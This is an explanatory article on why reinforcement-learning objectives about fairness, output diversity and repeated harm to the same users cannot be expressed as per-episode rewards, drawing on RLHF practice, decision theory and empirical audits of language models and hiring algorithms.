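# Training objectives that depend on many outcomes at once: fairness across users, diversity of outputs and repeated harm

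## What is an objective about a distribution of outcomes?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers use it, among other methods, to turn language models (programs that predict text) into assistants such as ChatGPT. Each attempt usually gets its own score, and training raises the average. This is enough for many purposes. For example, to train a coding assistant to write programs that run, developers can test each program and reward the assistant for those that do.

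Some goals do not break up this way. A developer may want a chatbot to help people equally well whether or not they write polished English, or to offer different people different ideas. No single answer can meet or miss such a goal, because the goal concerns how often various things happen across many answers. It is a distribution-level objective, meaning that its value depends on the probabilities of all the possible outcomes together and cannot be expressed as an average of separate scores.

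### Episodes, policies and rewards

An episode is one complete run that receives a score. A policy is the system's rule for acting, which gives each possible action a probability. A reward is a number that measures how good a step or result was.

Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), introduces these ideas with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat measures the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy starts out random, but over many episodes it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold. The return is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards counting for less. Because the same policy can earn different returns by chance, training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average return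 over all the episodes the policy could produce, weighted by their probability.

Chatbots are simpler because an episode in the standard set-up is just one prompt and one answer. A single score covers the whole answer, so the reward and the return are the same. The expected reward is then the average of the per-episode reward over the outcome distribution. The per-episode reward is a number assigned to each episode based on that episode alone. The outcome distribution gives the probability of every possible episode under a given policy and population of users. Training changes this distribution, but only in whatever direction raises the average.

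For a thermostat the designer can write the reward down. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to a worried question about a presentation, so developers fit one to human judgments. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The recipe that OpenAI set out for its InstructGPT model in 2022 starts from a model that already answers questions, because developers have trained it to imitate examples. From there it has four parts:

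1. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt and mark which is better.
2. Developers train a reward model on these comparisons. It is usually a language model itself, altered to put out a number, and it learns to give higher numbers to the answers people preferred.
3. The language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable.
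4. A KL penalty charges the trained model for moving its answer probabilities away from those of the reference model, the model from which this stage began. The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a language model that chases its scores without restraint can end up with answers that score well and serve people badly.

InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of a longer process called post-training. Another part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. This check also normally applies to one answer at a time.

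### Not every aggregate is a problem

The number of slurs per million answers is an aggregate measure, but a per-episode reward can easily reduce it by penalising every answer that contains a slur. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor et al., 2022) distinguishes instance harms, which a single output causes by itself, from distributional harms, which appear only in a model's aggregate behaviour. Its example of a distributional harm uses the phrase "he was a doctor", which is harmless by itself. If a model makes its doctors male more often than any other gender when nothing in the context calls for it, the pattern may do harm, but there is no particular sentence to penalise.

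*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) makes this distinction more precise, using yes-or-no features of a text and the average value a developer wants each feature to have. If every text should be about sports, the required average is 1.0. Each text must then have the feature, so texts can be checked one at a time. The paper calls this a pointwise constraint. If half the texts should mention a female character, the required average is 0.5, and no single text can meet or violate that requirement. Khalifa and colleagues argue that methods that maximise a reward computed separately for each output cannot enforce distributional conditions like this one (the next section gives the proof).

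Evaluators worked with aggregates early on. Rauh and colleagues classified 17 benchmarks for harmful text, 13 of them as measuring distributional harm.

### Equal quality of help

Three kinds of goal recur in this literature, one of which is for a system to serve different groups of users equally well. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested whether language models give worse help to people whose English is less fluent. They took real writing tasks that Chinese speakers had sent to chatbots and had a model translate each into English at several controlled levels of fluency. The levels covered content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling. Thirty-four open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) then answered the same 5,000 requests, and another model rated the answers on a five-point scale.

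Each additional point of fluency, on a four-point scale, was associated with 0.04 to 0.14 points more quality, depending on the aspect of fluency. Making a model ten times larger was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points. A writer who is weaker in several aspects at once loses more than the figure for any one of them. A reader wouldn't notice a tenth of a point in a single answer and may find the answer serviceable. The automatic ratings agreed only moderately with human ones (a correlation of 0.55), so the noise in one rating would be much larger than the difference. The gap appears only in averages over thousands of answers. The less fluent requests were machine-generated, so the size of the gap for real users remains uncertain.

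*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), also suggests that a chatbot whose answers vary with the user's name could reinforce stereotypes in aggregate without any single user noticing.

### Variety

Another family of objectives concerns open requests, where many answers would be equally good and the developer wants the model to give more than a few of them. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the 1,250 answers fell into two visible groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around time as a weaver. The river metaphor is fine as a single answer, and the lack of variety shows only when many answers are compared.

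The strength of the effect is disputed. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the metaphors with several methods, including clustering and labeling what each answer compares time to, and the results contradicted the two-group description. Schaeffer and colleagues also object that Jiang and colleagues compared the similarity of answers to one prompt with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, because answers to the same question will always be more alike. Jiang and colleagues also did not collect human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence does not establish the effect, but they leave open whether it is real.

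The objection is a good one, and it applies to the whole subject, because any claim that outputs vary too little needs a standard for how much they should vary. *NoveltyBench* (2025) comes closer to supplying one. It tests models on 1,100 prompts that should draw varied answers from people, and it includes answers from eight human annotators for 100 of the prompts. All twenty models it tested, which were leading ones at the time, lacked diversity, and larger models tended to be less diverse than smaller ones in the same family.

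### Harm that keeps falling on the same people

Any process that makes mistakes will sometimes fail someone, but repeatedly failing the same person is a different problem. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) named this outcome homogenization. They proposed measuring it by dividing the share of people who fail with every decision-maker they meet by the share expected if failures were independent. A value of 1 means such people are no more common than they would be by chance. Computing this ratio requires knowing which decisions concern the same person, however many decisions one has.

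The best field evidence comes from hiring algorithms that are not language models. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 4.2 million job applications from 2018 to 2022, which the vendor pymetrics screened using online games that applicants played. The algorithms declined to recommend roughly 42% of applications. A single rejection is not evidence of a problem, since employers with thousands of applicants must turn most of them down. But of the people who applied to ten positions, 4%, or one in 25, got no recommendation from any. If every application had independently carried the same 42% risk, this would have happened to about one person in 6,000. That comparison is rough, since some positions are stricter than others. With a baseline that allows for this, Bommasani and colleagues still found that more people were rejected for every position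 they applied to than chance predicts, at every number of applications. A likely reason is that the vendor stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so similar models were repeatedly applied to the same data.

Language models may do something similar when they screen applicants. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simulation in which 20 firms each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants received no interview from any firm, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen whom to interview independently. The simulation did not account for the possibility that some of the 20% were poor candidates for every job.

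*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) examined Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. When a question about a product included the verb "is", Rufus answered wrongly in 6 of 108 cases. When the question left it out ("This jacket machine washable?"), as is common in African American and Singaporean English, Rufus searched for other products in 25 of 36 cases. One irrelevant search is a minor nuisance, but a person who habitually writes this way would get one most of the time. A conversion tool wrote the dialect questions, so the audit is only indirect evidence of how Rufus treats people who speak these dialects.

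An objective about a distribution of outcomes is incomplete until someone specifies which population and which decisions it covers. In the hiring data, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants across all positions, a ratio of 0.90. US regulators may investigate discrimination when this ratio is below 0.8. When each position is measured separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 in 10.6% of the positions tested, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions.

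### The doctor story

In a simplified example, users ask a model for a short story about a doctor. The doctor is a woman with probability *p* and otherwise a man. All the stories are equally good, and the developer wants *p* to be 0.5.

The developer chooses the target, and someone else might prefer the real share of women among doctors. Either target lies strictly between 0 and 1, so a model that always writes about men or always writes about women misses it, even though none of its individual stories contains a fault. If the reward is the quality of the story, the expected reward is the same for every *p*, so training does not favor 0.5 over any other value.

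Real models over-represent men in some cases and women in others. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) reports that in 40 stories about a doctor by GPT-3.5, now an old model, 27 of the doctors were male and 13 were female. If *p* were 0.5, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 25, so even 40 stories give only moderate evidence, and one story gives practically none. Across all the occupations in the study, women were the protagonists in 172 of 360 stories. As in the hiring example, a nearly balanced total can hide an imbalance in one part. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) reports that ten newer models wrote too many women. Across 106 occupations, the median share of male characters was below 20% for every model, compared with 47% in US labour statistics.

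### One long episode or many short ones

Suppose one user asks for ten stories about doctors in a single conversation, and we want five of the doctors to be women. Whether the tenth doctor should be a woman depends on the previous nine, so scoring the tenth story alone is not enough. We can instead score the whole transcript, giving full marks when five of the doctors are women and fewer marks otherwise. A per-episode reward can do this because the whole conversation is one episode, and the reward can be any function of what the episode contains.

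If ten strangers ask for one story each, each of the ten transcripts has one doctor in it, and none shows the count of five. This case is harder to score, and the other examples divide the same way. Scoring is straightforward when one message asks for ten different metaphors, but not when ten people ask for one each and all receive the river metaphor. If a shopping assistant fails the same customer four times in one chat, a scorer can see the repetition and penalise it. If the four failures happen in separate chats over several months, each record holds one small failure, and somebody would have to join the records before any score could reflect the repetition.

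### A misleading name

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole spread of returns that a policy might earn, whereas ordinary methods estimate only the average. It can therefore distinguish a route to work that always takes 30 minutes from one that takes 20 or 40 with equal chance. Despite its name, it does not solve the problem described here, because the spread is one of scores, and each score still comes from a single episode. In the doctor example, every story earns the same score, so the spread of returns is a single point whether *p* is 0, 0.5 or 1. Even if the developer knew that spread perfectly, they could not learn from it how many of the doctors are women.

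## Why can no per-episode reward express some of these objectives?

In the doctor example, every story earned the same score, so the reward did not favor an even split. Giving different scores to stories about women and stories about men does not fix this, for a reason that applies to every per-episode reward, however sophisticated the reward model.

### An average of scores is a straight line

Suppose every user sends the same request. A story about a woman doctor earns a score of *a*, a story about a man earns *b*, and the model writes about a woman with probability *p*. The expected reward is then:

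expected reward = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* = *b* + *p* × (*a* − *b*)

This is a straight line when plotted against *p*. If *a* is larger than *b*, the line rises and the best value of *p* is 1. If *a* is smaller, the best value is 0. If they are equal, the line is flat and every value of *p* is equally good. No choice of *a* and *b* makes 0.5 the only best value.

The conclusion still holds for real stories, which differ in many ways besides the doctor's gender and each get their own score from the reward model. Suppose a balanced model writes about women half the time, and two one-sided models split its stories between them, one writing only those about women and the other only those about men. The balanced model's expected reward is the average of theirs. An average cannot exceed both numbers, so at least one of the one-sided models scores at least as high as the balanced one.

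The same holds for any episode and any reward. Expected reward is the sum, over all possible episodes, of each episode's probability times its score. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from this form of the training objective for language models. Because the scores are fixed, the sum is linear in the outcome distribution. If one policy is a blend of two others, its expected reward is the same blend of theirs.

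Fairness objectives can have the same problem. Suppose one version of a chatbot solves the problems of 90% of fluent writers and 50% of less fluent ones, and another version does the reverse. Assigning each user to a version at random solves the problems of 70% of each group. A developer who cares most about the worse-served group prefers the random assignment, because that group's figure rises from 50% to 70%. No per-episode reward can rank the random assignment above both versions.

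A tie between scores also breaks easily. If a reward model gives stories about women 0.501 on average and stories about men 0.500, the policy with the highest expected reward writes only about women. Training rarely goes that far, partly because the KL penalty keeps the model closer to the reference model. That penalty depends on the model's current probabilities, so it is not a per-episode reward in the sense used here (a later section covers its effect on variety).

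### What it means to express a goal

Whether a reward "expresses" a goal depends on how much we ask of it:

- The reward may merely *allow* what we want. A policy that meets the goal is among those with the highest expected reward, but so, perhaps, are many that do not.
- It may *single out* what we want, so that only policies that meet the goal come top.
- It may *rank* all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones.

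The doctor example gives different answers depending on the target:

| Goal for the share of women | Can a reward allow it? | Can a reward single it out? | Can a reward rank all policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly half | Yes, with equal scores | No | No |
| At least half, with no preference beyond that | Yes | Yes, by rewarding women | No |
| As many as possible | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A reward of 1 for each woman doctor is highest when *p* is 1, which meets the middle row's goal of at least half. But the reward is also higher at 0.9 than at 0.6, although the developer is indifferent between them. If writing about women more often made the stories slightly worse, the developer would want to stop at 0.5, but the reward would still increase with *p*.

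Most of the formal work tests whether a reward can rank policies the way the objective does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, explain that training often cannot find the best policy in a complex environment, so a reward has to rank the imperfect policies that training produces. They also show that the choice of test matters. If the task is defined as a single desired policy, and that policy always does the same thing in the same situation, some reward makes it optimal. But no reward makes a policy that has to randomise, such as playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, the only best policy, because if the mixture is optimal, then so is playing rock every time.

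### The independence axiom

The same problem arises in economics. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's choices between gambles can be described by assigning a number, called a utility, to each outcome. The teaching site EconPort gives the standard formula, in which a gamble's value is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. This is the formula for expected reward, with episodes as outcomes and policies as gambles.

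Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such utilities exist exactly when the person's preferences satisfy a short list of axioms. The person must be able to compare any two gambles, and the comparisons must be consistent. Preferences must be continuous, which roughly means that a small enough change in the probabilities never reverses a clear preference. The remaining axiom, independence, requires that the person prefers gamble A to gamble B exactly when they prefer a mixture of A and C to a mixture of B and C in the same proportions. The chance of getting C is the same in both mixtures, so it should not affect the preference.

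A developer who prefers an even split to stories only about men or only about women violates this axiom. The even split differs from a model that always writes about men in only half of the stories, which are about women instead of men. Under independence, the shared half cannot affect the preference, so a developer who prefers the even split to all men must also prefer all women to all men. By the same reasoning, a developer who prefers the even split to all women must prefer all men to all women, which contradicts the first preference.

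The theorem then gives the same answer as the straight line: no scores for individual stories represent the developer's preferences. (Whether it is irrational to break the axiom is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

### Comparing 17 ways of stating a goal

An average of per-episode scores is only one way to tell a learning system what to aim for. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways, or formalisms, including logical formulas that an episode must satisfy, rewards with a small memory, and arbitrary functions of the policy. For every pair of formalisms, Subramani and colleagues proved whether each can produce all the rankings of policies that the other can, in every environment with finitely many states and actions.

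The most general formalism for per-episode reward assigns a number to each trajectory, meaning the full record of an episode, and ranks policies by their average. The number can be anything and can depend on any detail of the trajectory, so the formalism's limits do not come from a badly designed reward model.

Subramani and colleagues prove one such limit with a small example. An agent chooses once between A and B, and the goal is to choose A with probability at least one half. All policies that do so are equally good, and all of them are better than the rest. Suppose a pair of scores, one for each option, produced this ranking. Always choosing A must beat always choosing B, so A needs the higher score. But always choosing A must also tie with choosing each option half the time, so A's score must equal the average of the two scores. That is possible only if the scores are the same, so no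 pair of scores can produce this ranking.

Some fairness rules only require a total to reach a threshold. US regulators use a 0.8 ratio in hiring, which is met when the recommendation rate for Black applicants, minus 0.8 times the rate for white applicants, is at least zero. With fixed numbers of applicants, each decision adds or subtracts its own small amount, so a per-episode reward can push this difference up, but it can't stop pushing it up once the difference passes zero.

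#### Averaging first or last

A per-episode reward can be any function of what happens within an episode, but the averaging across episodes always comes last. The threshold goal and the even split both require averaging first and then applying a function to the average. For the even split, we could score each story 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, average the scores to get *p*, and then rate the policy by how close *p* is to 0.5.

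*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) points out that the order of averaging and applying the function makes no difference if the function is linear, but it can matter otherwise. Averaging first lets good episodes make up for bad ones, whereas averaging last means each episode is scored on its own. A developer who refuses to let other users' good experiences offset one user's terrible one may therefore want to average last, though neither order is better for every purpose.

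An objective can also avoid this limit by scoring the policy's probabilities directly. Subramani and colleagues use entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. It is zero if the policy always does the same thing and highest if every option is equally likely. In their example, two choices earn the same reward and the objective penalizes entropy, so any mixture of the two ranks below always choosing either one. No per-episode reward can produce this ranking, because the average reward for a mixture always lies between the averages for its parts. If the objective rewards entropy instead, an even split becomes the only best policy. Entropy can have these effects because it is a property of the policy, not of any single episode.

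#### Three equally powerful alternatives

Subramani and colleagues proved that three much more expressive formalisms have the same power. Each rates a policy by an arbitrary function of one of the following:

- **The trajectory lottery.** This is their name for the probabilities of all possible trajectories, or in other words the outcome distribution.
- **The occupancy measure.** It records how often a policy is expected to take each action in each state and end up in each next state, with later steps counting for less.
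- **A list of expected rewards.** Each reward has its own average, and the function combines the averages.

Two policies have the same occupancy measure exactly when they have the same trajectory lottery. With enough reward functions, the list of averages also determines the occupancy measure. So any objective that can be written as a function of the occupancy measure, the trajectory lottery or the list of averages can also be written as a function of either of the other two.

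The number of rewards required may be very large, since the construction uses one for every combination of state, action and next state. An environment with 100 states and 10 actions would need 100,000. Simple goals need far fewer. The doctor example needs only one average, and a comparison between two groups of users needs two. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post about goals that combine several rewards, suggests that the easiest way to specify a problem is often to maximise one reward and use others to restrict what the system may do.

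This shows that such goals can be stated precisely, but not that anyone can train for them. Subramani and colleagues did not study which formalisms are practical, and they suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive ones in general. (Later sections look at special cases where people can.)

Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) show a related limit in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*. No stationary reward (one that stays the same over time) can express goals that are convex functions of how often an agent visits each state and takes each action. The paper's framework covers imitating a demonstrator and exploring an environment as widely as possible, so the limit is not specific to fairness or diversity.

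#### Policies that remember

Subramani and colleagues compare the 17 formalisms only on stationary policies, which choose an action from the current state alone. They chose this restriction because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce such policies. Their impossibility results still hold when policies can also use the past, because a formalism that cannot correctly rank the stationary policies cannot correctly rank a larger set that includes them.

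Occupancy measures do not always capture as much as outcome distributions. Suppose a model writes two stories about a doctor for each user. In one arrangement, half the users get two stories about women and the other half get two about men. In another, every user gets one of each, in random order. Women are equally common at each step in both arrangements, so if the state leaves out the earlier story, the occupancy measures are identical. But the outcome distributions differ, and a developer might care a lot about the difference.

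The restriction matters less for chatbots because a language model chooses each word based on the text so far. If we treat that whole text as the state, it already includes the model's memory of the conversation.

### Limits that disappear when we score whole episodes

Much of the research on what rewards can express is about a narrower kind, the Markov reward, which scores each step using only the current state and action, and sometimes the next state. The results sound similar to those above and are easy to misapply to chatbots. A chatbot's reward model usually scores the complete answer, so some of the limits on Markov rewards do not apply to it.

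In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that there are tasks no Markov reward captures, whether "task" means a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. In one example, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A reward that makes "always left" and "always up" equally good must make both moves optimal on squares that both policies reach, so switching between them is also optimal.

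Abel and colleagues excluded policies that act randomly and rewards that depend on history. Within those limits, they found that inexpressible tasks are not rare. They generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of some small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the sets, and more sets were inexpressible when the acceptable policies were less alike. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward if one exists and reports if none does.

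A score for the whole episode solves the grid problem because it can depend on whether the direction changed at any point along the path. It also solves another of their examples, in which an agent must use each of two actions in exactly one of two states. Subramani and colleagues adapted this example and showed that a reward with a small memory can express it.

One counterexample remains, in which a reward must distinguish two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Both policies produce the same episodes, so no per-episode reward can separate them, but for the same reason it is hard to see why a developer would care about the difference. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) re-examines the counterexamples from Abel and colleagues and finds that one type violates an assumption of the paper's theory and another violates an axiom. One can therefore dispute whether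 these are reasonable goals.

Skalse and Abate looked at three families of goals that people might actually want, and whole-episode scoring helps with them to different degrees.

**Caution about risk.** A cautious person may prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. The usual model passes the total reward through a curve that flattens as the total grows. Skalse and Abate proved that no Markov reward can do this across all possible trajectories, at least when the discount factor (the weight that each step's reward keeps relative to the step before) is 0.5 or more. Such a reward can only rescale the total and add a constant. Scoring the whole episode removes this limit. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes applying the curve to each episode's complete return and then averaging the results. With a square root as the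 curve, the certain reward scores about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66, which matches the cautious person's preference.

Skalse and Abate proved that a Markov reward can combine several objectives only by adding them up with fixed weights. Except in degenerate cases, this rules out maximising whichever objective does worst, maximising the number of objectives that reach a threshold, and maximising one objective while keeping another above a limit. Scoring whole episodes removes part of this limit. For example, if an answer should be both accurate and polite, the reward can be the lower of its two marks. But the linearity argument still applies in full when the objectives are the *average* quality of help for two groups of users, as the two versions of the chatbot showed, because each episode usually involves one person from one group and doesn't contain the averages we want to compare.

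Some objectives depend on what an agent could have done, whether or not it did it. For example, an agent can satisfy "You should always be able to return to the start" without ever going back. For any one known environment, a designer can write a reward that captures this instruction by working out in advance which states allow a return. Skalse and Abate proved that no single Markov reward captures it in every environment. Scoring whole episodes doesn't help much, because a record of what happened may not show what else was possible.

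Learning from whole-episode scores can also require a lot of data. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) considers a learner that has only recorded episodes, each marked a success only if every step went right. In the worst case, the number of episodes it needs doubles with each extra step, so 20 steps can require on the order of a million. The proof uses specially constructed environments, and ordinary tasks may be far easier.

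### Goals that only look distributional

Many goals that developers state as rates can be expressed as a per-episode reward. The simplest is "never do X", as with the penalty for slurs. If the penalty is one point, the expected reward is minus the probability of X. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, for Markov rewards, a set of policies is exactly the set of best policies for some reward if we can describe it by listing the allowed actions in each state. We can describe "never do X" this way, but not "do X half the time".

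A per-episode reward also works for "Do X as rarely as possible", and here it even ranks imperfect policies correctly. "Do X in at most 1% of answers, and below that I don't mind" is different because it sets a threshold, like the choice between A and B.

A developer can also give some people more weight, for example by counting each answer to a less fluent writer twice. This is still a per-episode reward, since the score depends only on that writer and that answer. It increases the group's influence on training, but it does not reward equality, and the weights stay the same even after the gap between groups has closed or reversed.

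If a chatbot could help everyone fully, a reward for each good answer would also produce equal treatment, and nobody would suffer repeated failures. The reward conflicts with these goals when some failures are unavoidable and the developer cares how they are distributed.

A per-episode reward can also handle variety that depends on the request. If French speakers should get answers in French and Spanish speakers answers in Spanish, we can check each answer against its own prompt. This suggests a method for the doctor story. We can toss a coin for each request and include the result in the prompt. The model gets 1 point for writing about a woman after heads or a man after tails, and 0 otherwise. It can get full marks only by following the coin, which means writing about a woman half the time.

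The trick singles out a policy that meets the target only while someone keeps supplying the coin tosses, and it still ranks the other policies wrongly. A model that ignores the coin but writes about women half the time also meets the target, yet it scores 0.5 on average, the same as a model that always writes about men.

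## Does treating the whole deployment as one long episode solve the problem?

A per-episode reward can balance ten doctor stories when one user asks for them all in one conversation, but not when ten users ask for one each. One defence of reward is that we could join the ten transcripts, or every transcript the model will ever produce, and score them as a single episode.

This defence has good theory behind it. In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, stated what researchers now call the reward hypothesis: any goal can be described as maximising the expected total of one numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* works out which goals this is true of. It takes preferences over complete histories, meaning everything the system has observed and done, and applies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to gambles between them. If the preferences satisfy the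 axioms, every history has a utility, and a reward follows immediately:

reward for a step = utility of the history with that step − utility of the history without it

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history (if the empty history has zero utility). For the doctor stories, let the utility be minus the absolute difference between the number of women and the number of men. If the stories so far include one more man than women, a story about a woman gets a reward of 1 and a story about another man gets −1. The developer's preference for an even split no longer violates the independence axiom, because the split is now a property of each history rather than of the probabilities.

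### Which axioms give which reward

The reward for a story in this example depends on all the earlier stories. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) proves that rewards become simpler as preferences satisfy stronger axioms. Each row of the table adds a stronger requirement to the original four axioms.

| Extra axiom | What it requires, roughly | Form of the utility |
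|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing more | A separate number for every complete history |
| Memorylessness | The past never changes how one ranks possible futures | Each step has a reward and a multiplier for everything after it |
| Additivity | One can improve each part of a history while ignoring the rest | A plain sum of rewards, one for each step |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the starting and final states matter | The final state's score minus the starting state's |

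Chess fits the last row, since only the result counts. Figure skating does not, because judges mark the whole performance.

If we treat each conversation as one step of the deployment, a developer who wants balance violates even memorylessness, because after five men they prefer a woman next, and after five women they prefer a man. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest a general fix: put more of the past into the state. If the state includes the number of men and women so far, the doctor goal satisfies all the axioms in the table, because only the final counts matter.

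So the defence works in theory, but it may require too much memory in practice. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* points out that a reward built from the four basic axioms generally requires remembering the entire history, and that a system with limited resources may be unable to compute it.

Even a longer episode cannot capture some goals. Suppose a developer wants to maximise one reward while keeping the *expected* value of another above a limit. Option A meets the limit and option B does not, so the developer prefers A. If each is mixed equally with an option C that easily meets the limit, both mixtures may meet it, and the developer will then prefer B's mixture if it earns more of the main reward. This reversal violates independence however long the histories are, because the limit applies to an average over possible histories.

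### Diamond's coin

Economists had a similar argument about fairness. In 1955 John Harsanyi applied the same axioms to a whole society. He proved that if individuals and society all satisfy them, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank its options by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

In 1967, Peter Diamond accepted the independence axiom for an individual's own choices but rejected it for society's. Suppose Ann and Ben have equal claims to one indivisible good, so giving it to Ann is as good for society as giving it to Ben. Tossing a coin still seems fairer than either, because it gives both of them a chance. Independence rules this preference out, since the toss is a mixture of two equally good options and must be as good as they are.

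His objection also applies to whole deployments. If the record shows only who received what, a utility over records cannot rank the toss above the best choice made without one. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, prove a general version of this for any score that depends on how often each situation and action occurred in one run of fixed length. They show that some policy that remembers the past and never randomises does at least as well as every other policy. Randomising may be harmless, but it is never needed to get the best expected score.

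#### Fair treatment as part of the outcome

Defenders of the axioms, notably the philosopher John Broome, reply that Diamond described the outcomes in too little detail. "Ann gets the good after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ann gets the good because an official picked her", and the fair one can have a higher utility. The toss is then no longer a mixture of the two direct gifts, so preferring it does not violate independence.

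Mark Machina's 1989 story about a coin toss makes this reply attractive. A mother tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat, and her daughter wins. Her son objects that she preferred tossing a coin to giving the treat to his sister, so she should toss again. The obvious answer is that he has had his chance. The first toss still matters, so a description of the situation that leaves it out is incomplete.

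This reply has two problems, though. If any detail of the procedure can make two outcomes different, someone can explain away every apparent violation of the axioms by redescribing the outcomes, and the axioms no longer rule anything out. Broome's solution is to separate two outcomes only when a rational person could prefer one to the other, but the axioms don't specify when such a preference is rational. The axioms also require a ranking of every possible gamble, including some that make little sense, such as a guarantee that Ann will win a fair toss.

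The main difficulty for training is that the record has to show the procedure. A story about a male doctor reads the same whether the model had an even chance of writing about a woman or no chance at all. A scorer could look at the model's probabilities, but the score would then no longer be a per-episode reward. The alternative is to include the random choice in the transcript. The method from the previous section does this by putting the result of a coin toss in the prompt, which applies the philosophers' reply in practice.

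### Ten stories, judged two ways

A developer has to decide whether to judge a system on giving a fair chance or on producing an even result, because these are different goals. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) separates two objectives that earlier work had treated as the same. The first averages the results of infinitely many runs and scores that average, called the *expected distribution*. The second scores the *finite sample* from each run and then averages the scores. As the previous section explained, the order matters for a curved objective such as closeness to an even split.

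Suppose a model writes ten stories, and its penalty is the squared difference between the share of women and one half. Four models might behave as follows:

| Model | Penalty on the expected distribution | Chance of exactly five women | Average penalty on the ten stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates, starting at random | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin for every story | 0 | 25% | 0.025 |
| Tosses one coin and repeats the result ten times | 0 | 0% | 0.25 |
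| Always writes about men | 0.25 | 0% | 0.25 |

The first three models all have a perfect expected distribution, but the actual stories from the model that tosses only one coin are as bad as those from the model that always writes about men. This is the same problem as in Diamond's case, with the ten stories as the indivisible good.

Some algebra shows what joining the episodes achieves. If a model writes *n* stories independently, each about a woman with probability *p*, then:

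average penalty = (1 − 1/*n*) × (*p* − ½)² + 1/(4*n*)

With one story, the first term vanishes and the penalty is 0.25 for every *p*, which is the flat line from the previous section. With two or more stories, *p* = ½ is the only best value for a model that treats its requests independently. Separate scores could not single out that value, but the joint score does, and it needs only two stories rather than a whole deployment (a later section covers rewards for small sets of answers).

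The last term is the penalty for chance, and it shrinks as *n* grows. A coin-tossing model typically misses an even split by about 16 percentage points over ten stories, 1.6 points over a thousand and 0.05 points over a million. More generally, Mutti and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much a developer loses by optimising for the expected distribution when results are judged on a finite sample. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs.

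A chatbot company that wants balance across a million users can therefore have the model choose at random, without any memory of other chats. Balance for each user is harder. If a million people each ask for ten stories in ten separate chats, and the model makes each doctor a man or a woman with equal probability, about one in nine people will get at least eight doctors of the same gender.

In small simulations, Mutti and colleagues compared how the best policy for each objective performs when only one run counts. In one task, an agent had to copy an expert that split its time between two states in a ratio of one to two. The policy that remembered its past matched the ratio in every 12-step run, while the randomising policy sometimes missed it. An exploration task with 6-step runs gave the same pattern.

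Making the run longer does not always close the gap, even if the run never ends. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024) prove this in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, contrary to an earlier suggestion by Mutti and colleagues. In the paper's counterexample, an agent makes one random choice at the start and stays in the resulting state for ever. The model that tosses one coin and repeats the result has the same problem, and its stories will stay unbalanced however many it writes unless it keeps randomising.

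### The price of a single score

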